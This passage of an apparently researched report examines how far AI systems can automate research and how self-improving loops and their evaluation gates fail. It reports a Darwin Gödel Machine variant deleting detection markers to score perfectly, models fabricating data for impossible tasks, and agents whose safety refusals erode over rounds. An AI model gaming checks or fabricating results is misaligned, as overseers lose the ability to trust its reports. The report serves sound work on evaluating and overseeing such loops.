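Research also involves many small choices of direction, such as which possible cause of a crash to investigate first. Anthropic tested whether models could make these choices, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, gave various models the work up to each moment, and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

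Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice of next move 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time on the same problems. This is a real improvement, but both percentages overstate how well the models choose compared with the researcher, because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher chose badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

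Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge simply favoured other models' suggestions, and the low figure suggests that it did not. The models may still have chosen well in the other 80% of cases, since a suggestion that only matched a strong human move would not count as better.

Suppose 20 of every 100 decisions in a research session are weak. At the rates Anthropic measured, a loop that always took the model's suggestion would improve on about 13 of the weak decisions and 16 of the strong ones. In the other 71 cases, the suggestion would make no difference or be worse. The loop would do much better if it overruled people only when their decisions were weak. Anthropic could identify the weak decisions because it knew how each session ended, which nobody knows when making the decision.

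SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, tests judgment at an earlier point, before anyone has run an experiment. The twelve models tested on it were biased toward optimism. How much that matters depends on how long an idea takes to test. In a hypothetical case, a loop has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work, and its model approves 9 of the good ideas and 60 of the bad ones. With five-minute experiments, the loop can test all 69 in less than six hours and discard the failures. If each test takes a week of training on the same machines, the loop needs 69 weeks. An over-optimistic model is therefore tolerable in a loop like autoresearch but could ruin one that trains large models, unless some quicker test rules out the bad ideas first.

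### Whole research projects

Two groups outside the large AI companies have asked agents to take a research question from the first idea to a finished result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues designed what they call a shadow evaluation. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an AI system only the question behind each. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network. For each question, the system did its own research and wrote a paper, which the researchers who wrote the original paper graded.

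The system used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from the publisher of *Nature*, reports that it did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors, wrote a respectable literature review, caught its own fabrications and did not cheat on its measures. But the original authors scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The system had settled on hypotheses too early and failed to go back when a method did not work. It reviewed its own work too leniently, kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little, and left much of its time and computing budget unused.

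Those are mostly faults of judgment. An agent that can run hundreds of experiments but doesn't abandon a bad hypothesis will produce a lot of evidence about the wrong thing. Still, two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge a rival approach to their own question harshly. Some other researchers thought a harness with stricter guardrails would fix part of the problem, and Kapoor's team is still improving the system.

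Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, used a numerical target instead of a grade. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which agents try to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars on computing, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

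This result is compatible with the 97% in Anthropic's study because the two tests compare agents with different kinds of human work. Anthropic's agents competed against two people who had a week, while Epoch AI's competed against a successful invention, chosen from all the ideas that researchers had tried, including those that failed. Few human researchers would match a given published advance on request either. But a loop meant to replace a research team has to produce such advances occasionally, and in October 2026 the agents were far from matching this one.

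### Getting better at a question no longer worth asking

A loop that keeps avoiding handovers after the company has hired more staff is pursuing a goal that has become wrong. A goal can also remain sound but no longer matter much. Suppose the support assistant receives 4,000 billing questions a day, and a loop set to resolve more of them raises the share resolved from 80% to 95% over several months, or 600 more questions a day. The company then redesigns its invoices, and billing questions fall to 200 a day. The loop goes on to raise the share to 97%, and this gain passes the acceptance gate like the others, but it helps only four more customers a day. Another 5,000 customers a day ask about deliveries, and resolving one percentage point more of their questions would help 50.

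The number of people asking about deliveries would reveal the problem, but it is not part of the billing score.

The loop could solve this particular problem by choosing its own goals, for example by working on whichever topic has the most unresolved cases. The directing agent in A-Evolve-Training did roughly this, using a leaderboard that could reveal when a development score was no longer useful. But however many levels of goals the loop can revise, it takes the top one as given. Here, somebody chose "fewest unresolved cases" as the top goal, and it would stop being a good one if, say, the company found that a telephone call served customers with complicated problems better.

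In a related distinction, Chen and colleagues divide the work of setting a research direction into verifying that an idea is good and choosing what deserves evaluation. Better evaluators help only with verification, because an evaluator can only score what somebody has decided to submit to it. So even rapid progress on testing would not by itself produce a loop that changes research direction when it should.

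### How much steering remains

Large AI companies have begun to publish figures on how often their staff guide the agents that do research for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts agents' tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Over six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

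OpenAI also sorted its agents' text by type of research work. High-level planning made up a minimal share, while troubleshooting and monitoring training runs had grown noticeably since January. This measure probably understates planning somewhat, because a decision to switch projects takes a dozen words and the resulting code may take thousands. Still, the result is consistent with the company's own description of who makes the decisions.

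An update in November showed how uneven the agents' abilities are. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. The 46% can't be compared directly with the September figure, which covered longer tasks and counted only those that had succeeded.

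Google DeepMind's figures show a similar pattern. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) supports this with figures from September, when AI wrote 91.3% of the code changes inside the company but only 11.9% of the changes submitted for merging were fully autonomous. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the agent over several turns or rewrote central parts themselves.

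Google DeepMind counts a change as "fully autonomous" if it took fewer than three turns of human instruction. OpenAI's standard is stricter, since it counts even a single intervention. By that standard, Google DeepMind's share of autonomous changes would be the same or lower.

These figures explain how the same company can describe its progress in such different terms. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next models. That is compatible with people steering 88% of the changes, since it isn't a closed loop.

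Such numbers show what people did, but are weaker evidence of what people had to do. A researcher who interrupts an agent may be preventing a serious mistake, trying a new idea, or just asking for a different chart layout. To tell these apart, a company would have to let agents finish a random sample of tasks undisturbed and compare the results with those of steered tasks. If the results were equally good, much of the steering would be habit. Until someone does this, the figures are best treated as an upper limit on how much autonomy companies currently trust their agents with, and only a rough guide to how much the agents could handle.

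### A lasting barrier or one more skill

*When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues' report on an expert workshop, describes two views of the growing use of AI in research. Some observers take it as a sign that full automation is coming. Others consider it a mundane extension of the software that researchers already use. Much of the disagreement is about whether models can acquire what researchers call taste, a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

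There are good reasons to think taste in choosing research problems will remain a barrier. Models learn fastest where they can make many attempts and quickly find out which ones worked. But it may take years to find out whether a problem was worth studying, and nobody learns what the rejected alternatives would have produced. Anthropic, which is more optimistic than most, accepts that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and model designs can produce this kind of judgment. It considers the possibility that this would require a new idea on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind all current leading models. Kapoor thinks full automation of open-ended research is still far off.

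The counterargument is that people have said similar things about other abilities that models later gained. Anthropic points out that models once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, and then became good at both. On the most open-ended coding tasks that its staff give to Claude, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another Claude model did the judging. The company also argues that research depends less on taste than researchers think. Ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, a loop could make a lot of progress with mediocre judgment and many experiments.

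That last argument is persuasive for work with a clear measure of success, such as making a model's training faster. It is less persuasive for the kind of project that Kapoor's team tested. Their system had computing time to spare but poor judgment about how to use it, and more experiments would not have helped because it had stopped looking for alternatives.

The evidence that models' judgment is improving comes mostly from decisions whose results appear within the same working session, and from a company that sells the models. The contrary evidence comes from whole projects, but each of the two outside tests is a single measurement, so it can't show whether models are getting better. Repeating the shadow evaluation and InnovationEval with each new generation of models would do more to settle the question than further figures on how much code AI writes.

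The uncertainty matters less for the support assistant than for an AI laboratory. A company can let agents find and build improvements to refund handling while a person decides about once a month whether refunds are the right thing to work on. That decision takes perhaps an hour, far less time than reading every accepted change. Removing all human review would save that hour, but the agents might spend the rest of the month on a problem the company no longer has.

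## Testing a change that no person will check

Someone who spends an hour a month on the support assistant's goals will never see the individual changes, and in a closed loop nobody else will either. If a bad change scores well, it goes live and later changes build on it. Chen and colleagues argue that every improvement loop is in effect a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment, and that the loop can be no better than that signal.

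The gate is therefore the main technical difficulty, because there are many proposals but few reliable ways to tell which ones are good.

### From proof to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how much a passing result can be trusted. The support assistant could use all four kinds.

| Evaluator, strongest first | Use in the support assistant | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or other formal check | Proves that the refund tool can't pay out more than the order cost | Somebody wrote down the wrong rule |
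| Running the code | Replays past tickets and compares the refunds with the records | The past tickets don't include the case that goes wrong |
| Learned reward model or AI judge | Grades answers for clarity and tone | The judge has biases that the loop can exploit |
| The model's opinion of its own work | Asks the assistant how sure it is | The model can be confidently wrong |

The most reliable checks work for only a narrow range of tasks. A proof checker will not accept a false proof however long the loop runs, but it cannot determine whether a refusal was tactful. An AI judge can grade almost anything. In the work that Chen and colleagues review, such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but they favoured long answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. A reward model is trained to predict how people would rate an answer. As a loop optimises against it, true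 quality at first rises with the score, then falls while the score keeps rising.

The loops with the best results use the top two kinds of check. AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, both score each candidate by running a program. At the other end, one study had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round led them to add more new information again.

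Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. It could partly reflect the tasks, since mathematics and code may be easier to improve at than conversation. A better test would change only the check and keep the loop and the tasks the same. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came close to this by having three models revise their own harnesses on 89 command-line tasks, with and without tests that showed which attempts had succeeded.

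Without the tests, the average success rate fell from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With them, the average rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. These differences are in the expected direction but small. With the same unmodified harness, the smallest model scored 59.4% in one set of runs and 56.9% in another, so chance could explain much of the change.

The tests were much more useful for choosing among answers. When each model made five separate attempts at a task and kept one that passed, the average rose to 82.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain from redesigning harnesses comes from repeated attempts. The support assistant can't use repeated attempts this way, because a new customer's question doesn't come with a test that identifies the right answer.

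### A good gate and mostly bad proposals

Even a fairly accurate gate can accept many unhelpful changes if most proposals are unhelpful. Suppose that 10% of the assistant's 1,000 daily proposals would help, and that the gate passes 80% of the helpful ones and 5% of the rest. It would accept 80 of the 100 helpful changes and 45 of the 900 others, so 36% of the 125 accepted changes would do nothing or cause harm. Over a week, the assistant would gain 560 helpful changes and 315 unhelpful ones.

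*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) works through the same numbers for drug trials to show why a 5% error rate does not mean that 5% of positive results are wrong. The share of positive results that are wrong depends heavily on how many of the candidate drugs work.

| Proposals that would help | Helpful changes accepted | Worthless changes accepted | Worthless share of accepted changes |
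|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 1% | 8 | About 50 | 86% |

A successful loop would presumably move down this table, because it makes the easy improvements first. The gate would then become less trustworthy even though nobody had changed it. A stricter gate helps a lot if it still accepts as many helpful changes. If it passed only 1% of the worthless proposals, it would accept 9 of them alongside the 80 good ones, and the worthless share of accepted changes would fall to about 10%. In practice, a stricter gate usually rejects more good changes too.

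Accepted changes also tend to look better than they are. In Colquhoun's simulations, a treatment with a true effect of 1.0 had an average measured effect of 1.14 in the trials that passed the usual significance test, because trials that overestimated the effect were more likely to pass. A loop that added up the measured gains from its accepted changes would overstate its progress for the same reason.

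### The best of a hundred useless changes

The problem gets worse when a loop tries many candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. Suppose the test has 1,000 items and each candidate gets a different result from the current version on 100 of them. If a candidate is no better overall, each of those differences is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The expected net gain is then zero, with a standard error of √100 = 10 items, or one percentage point.

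Suppose the loop tests 100 such candidates. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best useless candidate would look about 2.5 points better than the current version. A single candidate would do that well by luck less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the items are independent, and so is each candidate's luck. Real candidates often share most of their code and so succeed and fail together, which would make the best candidate's apparent gain smaller.

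A gate could require a larger lead. A required lead of roughly 3.3 points would keep the chance that any of the 100 useless candidates passes at about 5%, but a candidate that was truly two points better would then pass only about one time in ten. With 4,000 items, the standard error would halve, the required lead would fall to about 1.65 points, and the same candidate would pass about three times in four. Alternatively, the company could test the winner again on 1,000 new items, where a useless candidate's expected lead is zero. This works well once, but a loop that runs every day would need a constant supply of new items or have to reuse the old ones.

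### How a test set wears out

Reusing test items does more damage when each result influences the next proposal. The loop keeps changes that happened to score well, builds on them and tests the new version on the same items, so the system gradually adapts to the peculiarities of those items.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that reusing a holdout set can make pure noise look predictive. The researchers generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and set half aside as a holdout set for checking results. A simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them. Because the labels were random, no method could predict new ones with more than 50% accuracy, yet this one scored over 63% on both halves. The holdout set was no longer a valid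 check because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

Their remedy is to reveal as little of the holdout set as possible. The loop develops a candidate on its own data and submits it to a program that has sole access to the holdout set. If the candidate's scores on the two sets are close, the program only confirms the score the loop already had. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops evaluating candidates. The loop can therefore use a large holdout set to test an enormous number of candidates, provided that few of them are found to overfit, meaning that they fit the peculiarities of the data.

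This only partly solves the support assistant's problem. The guarantee assumes that the holdout tickets come from the same population as future ones, which stops being true when the company introduces a new tariff. It also doesn't correct for a score that measures the wrong thing.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary reuse of test data does less damage than the theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. The agents showed little overfitting when they saw full scores, and their models performed just as well when the only feedback was whether each one beat the best so far. The agents overfit badly only when the researchers gave them the test examples and told them to maximise the score above all else. In that case the score reached a new high 102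 times, and 38 of those highs were more than 10% better than the score on data the agents had never seen.

Bertran and colleagues could detect these cases by giving a new agent a short description of the method and asking it to reproduce the result without the test examples. The agent failed to reproduce any of the 38 inflated results, and failed to reproduce only 6 of the 64 others. A closed loop could run this check automatically, though it would have to train each model again.

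Most companies could not rely on the accompanying guarantee, because their test sets are smaller than the study's. With 5,000 examples, 50 attempts and up to seven improvements, the basic formula puts the true score within 2.4 points of the measured one at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh. With 1,000 examples, those margins grow to 5.3 and 10.5 points, far too wide to confirm a two-point gain.

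A protected test also leaves fewer evaluations for trying candidate changes. In an example from *RoboPhD* (2026), an optimiser with a budget of 1,500 evaluations could try about 7 candidates with 200 examples set aside for validation, or about 13 with 100. The smaller set led to better final results in all eight comparisons, even though it gave less protection against overfitting. *VERSE* (2026) points out that many developers skip this protection and report their gains on the same benchmark they used for the search. It describes an optimiser that receives its score on the validation tasks but never their content.

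### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own code, shows what a loop can achieve with tests in place of proofs, and how a loop can defeat such tests. Zhang and colleagues built each round as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier versions. It favours versions that score well and have few descendants, but every version keeps some chance.
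2. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. It receives that proposal as a programming task and writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts ten programming problems. The system discards it if it can no longer edit code, and otherwise gives it more problems. On SWE-bench, only the top performers go on to a 200-problem test.

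The first version could do little more than run commands and overwrite whole files. Later versions could view and replace parts of a file, try a problem several times and have a model choose the best attempt. The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and, in a separate run, from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages.

Some of the gain was clearly real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

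But the Polyglot run also suggests that selection inflated the best agent's score. That agent scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used during the search and 30.7% on the full set. The original agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the 50 problems don't seem to have been easier.

The archive was also important because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents. A gate that accepted only improvements would have ended that line of development. An archive can keep weak versions because no customer uses them, but the support assistant would need a separate, stricter gate for what goes live. Ren and colleagues describe a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by the performance of a version's descendants as well as the version itself.

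In another run, Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of stopping its underlying model from imitating tool calls. The model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output, such as a report that all tests had passed, without having run the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers later appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. They scored each version on how well it avoided such imitation.

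One version partly fixed the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check detected no problem even though the fault remained. The difference was visible only in the code, and a gate that picked the highest score would have chosen the second version.

The agent had done this without being able to see the checking code. Zhang and colleagues found that such tricks were more common when the agent could see that code, so hiding it helped. But hiding it wasn't enough, because the check relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. A safer design would have the surrounding system record every tool call in a log that the loop can't edit.

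### Results that nobody obtained

Agents also invent evidence when no one has set them a score to exploit. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven leading models 33 research tasks that they could not complete honestly, for example because a data file was empty. The only correct response was to say so and stop. Of the 231 runs, 34.2% had integrity problems, which includes both flawed work and the 36 runs (15.6%) that human graders judged to be outright misconduct.

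When data were missing, all seven models made some up, although some disclosed it. Claude received a file of machine readings that contained only column headings. It reported 2,400 rows of data, calculated vibration and temperature statistics, and issued a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist. Claude still had the fewest cases of misconduct, with one across 33 tasks, compared with twelve for Kimi.

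Removing the instructions that pressed the models to finish reduced undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models invented data just as often. This still helps a loop, because a gate can reject a result labelled as synthetic. The overall rate is a poor guide to everyday work, since Yang and colleagues designed every task as a trap. But it does show that a gate shouldn't accept an agent's own account of its tests. The evaluator should rerun the tests and check that the data exist.

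### Code that passes its tests

Real tests can still miss much of what a reviewer would object to. SWE-bench counts a problem as solved if the code passes a set of automated tests. METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written solutions to these problems. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

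The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Many of these had poor style or ignored the project's standards, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. The tests rarely rejected valid solutions, doing so for only one of 27 problems in a small check.

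Some of the rejections would matter less in a loop whose code no person reads, though good style would still help anyone who later had to find a fault in that code during an outage. METR also cautions that the agents had only one attempt and, unlike a human developer, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. For the models METR studied, maintainers would have rejected roughly half the changes accepted by a gate that relied on these tests alone.

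### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could look for the faults that tests miss. It can read every change in full, which a tired human reviewer may not do. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That is encouraging, but the estimate doesn't include how many sound changes the reviewer would have blocked.

An AI reviewer's effect on the gate depends on how often it catches bad changes and how often it wrongly rejects good ones. Suppose it examines the 125 changes that the support assistant's gate accepts each day, catching a third of the 45 worthless ones and wrongly rejecting a tenth of the 80 good ones. That leaves 30 worthless and 72 good changes, so the worthless share falls from 36% to 29%. This modest benefit assumes that the reviewer spots worthless changes as well as it spotted those bugs.

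False alarms are a concern. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) tested 18 versions of leading models on questions about research conduct. The models sometimes classified legitimate research as misconduct because it superficially resembled a violation. Larger models and models that reasoned longer were not reliably better.

The quality of a review also depends on what the reviewer can see. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which coding agents carried out whole research projects. When automated reviewers read only the finished papers, the best agent's work scored as well as the average human submission to a major conference. Reviewers who could also examine the code and data found those scores too generous. An AI reviewer for the support assistant should therefore see the change itself and the raw test results, not just the summary written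 by the agent that made the change.

A reviewer built on the same model as the agent is likely to miss the faults that the agent misses. Chen and colleagues cite training loops that used a model's own confidence as the reward and so reinforced its most confident mistakes. A reviewer built on another company's model might help, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. To measure this, a company could plant known faults in a sample of changes and count how many both the tests and the reviewer miss.

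### Evaluators that change with the system

A fixed evaluator becomes less useful as the system masters it or learns to exploit it, so some researchers improve the evaluator alongside the system. Chen and colleagues describe research agents that revise their own grading criteria, training methods that focus on the model doing the checking, and models that grade other models' judgments. In one framework, called Red Queen, the criteria evolve in competition with the systems being graded.

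There is a good case for letting the loop change its evaluator. If customers start asking about a new tariff, a test made up of last year's tickets can't measure how well the assistant answers them. But the loop then needs a way to decide whether to accept the new evaluator. If it uses the old evaluator to decide, the old one's blind spots can carry over. If it keeps whichever evaluator gives the assistant the best marks, the standard will fall.

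The assistant and its AI judge can also go wrong together. Suppose the assistant begins to give vague but friendly answers, and customers leave without complaining. The company then retrains the judge on recent conversations that seemed to end well. The judge learns to prefer vague answers, the assistant's score rises, and the next round of changes makes the answers even vaguer. Detecting this requires evidence that neither the assistant nor the judge can influence, such as payment records. A-Evolve-Training's agents could tell that their development score had become misleading only because they also had a leaderboard they couldn't edit.

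Changing the evaluator therefore only moves the problem, but this can still be worthwhile because checking one judge takes far less work than checking everything it grades. If the support assistant's judge changed once a week, a person could grade 200 tickets by hand at three minutes each and compare the results with the judge's. That would take ten hours, while reading every accepted change would take 875 hours a week. If the judge normally agreed with the person 80% of the time, the sample would usually reveal a drop to 70% but could easily miss a drop to 77%.

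Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether such arrangements stabilize or amplify their own biases. The support assistant's loop would still formally be closed, since nobody would approve any of its changes, but its reliability would depend on the person who grades those 200 tickets.

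## Errors that build up over many rounds

A loop can go wrong even if its gate makes very few serious mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 accepted changes to the support assistant carries a harm that no test reveals, such as an instruction that leads the assistant to ignore reports of stolen cards. The chance that 1,000 accepted changes are all free of such harm is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The loop accepts 125 changes a day, so after eight days there is about a 63% chance that it has let in at least one hidden harm. After thirty days the chance is about 98%.

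This assumes that the changes are independent. A gate ten times as good would only extend the eight days to eighty. Spot checks are of limited help, because an engineer who reads 40 of the week's 875 accepted changes has less than a 5% chance of reading any particular one.

Harm can also build up through drift, a gradual shift in which no single change looks bad. A test with a margin of error of about one percentage point can't detect that today's version is 0.1 points worse at spotting fraud than yesterday's. If that happens every day, the assistant will be nine points worse after ninety days, even though each daily comparison looked normal.

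### Training on the model's own output

The best-known cause of drift is training a model on text that an earlier version wrote. Each round uses only a sample of what the earlier version could write, and rare material can drop out of the sample by chance. If 1% of the support assistant's conversations are about closing a dead relative's account, a random sample of 200 conversations has a 13% chance of containing none. If the next version learns only from a sample with none, and the version after that learns only from the next version's output, nothing reintroduces the topic.

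Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

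Few companies would throw away all their original data, so replacing it entirely with generated data is an extreme case. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines the more realistic practice of adding generated data to the old data. In a simple mathematical model, the error keeps growing if each round's data replace the previous round's, but it stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds follow, if the new data are added to the old.

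Performance on rare topics declines first, and an average score hides the decline. A company would notice sooner if it scored each topic separately, using questions that real customers wrote.

### Loss of variety

Training can narrow the range of strategies a model uses even when every answer it learns from is correct. In reinforcement learning, a strategy becomes more common if it earns more reward than the model's average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for this process that resemble those biologists use for competing types in a population. In these equations, a correct strategy that applies less generally can gradually become less common until the model stops using it.

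Suppose the support assistant uses two sound methods equally often for billing disputes, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. If each round scales each method's share in proportion to its success rate, the assistant will use the first method for about 91% of disputes after twenty rounds. The overall success rate will rise from 85% to 89%, which any gate would accept. But if the company then redesigns its invoices and the first method stops working, the assistant will rarely try the other one.

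These results are mathematical and don't show how often real loops lose a strategy they later need. An operator could check for such losses by giving each version many attempts at the same problems. If a version solves more problems than an earlier version on the first attempt, but fewer within fifty attempts, it has probably lost some alternative strategies.

### Judgments that confirm themselves

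A model that grades its own work can reinforce whatever it already favours. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) asked a two-billion-parameter model to give each of its answers a reward from 0 to 9, without providing criteria, and trained it on the rewards it chose. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most of the prompts were about the model itself.

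The runs produced very different models. One declared love for the universe, another voiced loyalty to the Party, and a third wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. One learned to say that its answer was "complete and well-structured" and deserved full marks. Before training, the model had always denied having feelings, but many of the trained versions claimed to have them. Some of those had simply started answering yes to everything.

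Zhong calls this a toy project, and a small model grading itself without criteria is about the weakest judge anyone could build. Still, a company could use a similar design to check its own loop. Zhong's runs had the same starting point and the same prompts, and differed only by chance and in which of two wordings Zhong used to ask for the reward. The company could run two copies of its loop from the same starting point on the same data. If the copies came to disagree about questions that have a right answer, the company would know that its evaluator was not preventing drift.

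Using a separate model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's traits can pass to the model it scores through the scores alone. The effect varies between setups and sometimes reverses, so an operator who knew the judge's traits still could not predict it.

### Safety behavior that weakens without an attacker

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and a loop can wear this training away while optimizing for something else. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured the safety of several self-improving agents before and after they improved. In the cases in this table, the agents' weights never changed.

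| What changed | Safety measure | Before | After | After a cautionary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's memory, over three rounds | Refused to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| The order of steps in a coding system, over 20 rounds | Refused to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memories of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance | Chose an action against the user's or company's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

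The coding agent's memory held strategies it had worked out while fixing ordinary software faults. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without checking whether it fits the new case. For the coding system in the second row, they traced part of the decline to a learned step that looked harmless, which was to write three answers and keep the best. The system tended to choose detailed answers, and when someone asked for malicious software, the most detailed answer was also the most dangerous.

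Changes to the weights had a similar effect. Several models that trained on tasks they had set themselves became less safe, even though the tasks contained nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues tested two of these models every ten training steps and found that safety declined slowly and fairly steadily.

Memory caused a more sudden failure in a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, where an agent behaved safely until about round 60 and then became unsafe. In the ten rounds before the change, it had received a high rating for granting one unreasonable refund. The agent inferred that refunds lead to high ratings and began granting them too freely. The support assistant would be most exposed to this kind of failure, and a monthly safety test could miss it for weeks.

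These experiments have limits. The researchers wrote the memories in the table's last row by hand, and the customer-service simulation used only ten test questions at each point. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist the decline better. But the decline appeared in every kind of loop Shao and colleagues tried, and simple remedies recovered only part of the loss. An operator can detect the decline by testing every version on the same set of harmful requests and, for the support assistant, by tracking how often it offers refunds nobody asked for.

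### Faults that later versions inherit

If an agent saves a faulty tool, the mistake affects everyone who encounters that tool later, not just one customer. Shao and colleagues tested agents built on eight leading models with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files, and the agent could save the tool it wrote for the job. The second was similar but risky, because the new archive might contain a file designed to overwrite something important. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In roughly half of those failures the saved tool was faulty, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent left out a safety check when using it.

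A tool that works for its first use can also fail when an agent reuses it for something else. One agent built a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in patients' ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify someone. Testing it on customer records would not have revealed this fault.

Agents that adopt outside tools can inherit deliberately planted faults. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and offered them to agents. Of the six models tested, the one that refused most often still refused only 7.3% of them. When told to assess each project's safety before using it, that model refused 69%.

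Stored findings can also carry errors into later rounds. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a research agent called DeepScientist that uses a finding to guide later experiments only after it has passed a more careful test. This reduces the number of false findings, but the survey reports that research agents have not yet been tested on whether they can recover after accepting a finding that turns out to be wrong. An inherited fault shows up as the same error in tasks that have little else in common. To trace the fault, an operator needs a record of which tools and findings each version relied on.

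### Scientific amnesia

Loops can also fail to carry over lessons from earlier rounds. A company may train a model again and again, each time on new examples of what people prefer, and learn nothing about how to train it better. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, call this "scientific amnesia". Unlike in ordinary forgetting, the model may keep its abilities, but the system that trains it keeps rediscovering the same settings and repeating the same mistakes.

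Lin and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose five signs to look for:

- repeating strategies that have already failed
- falling further behind the best known strategy with each round
- finding that strategies which worked on one kind of task stop working on related ones
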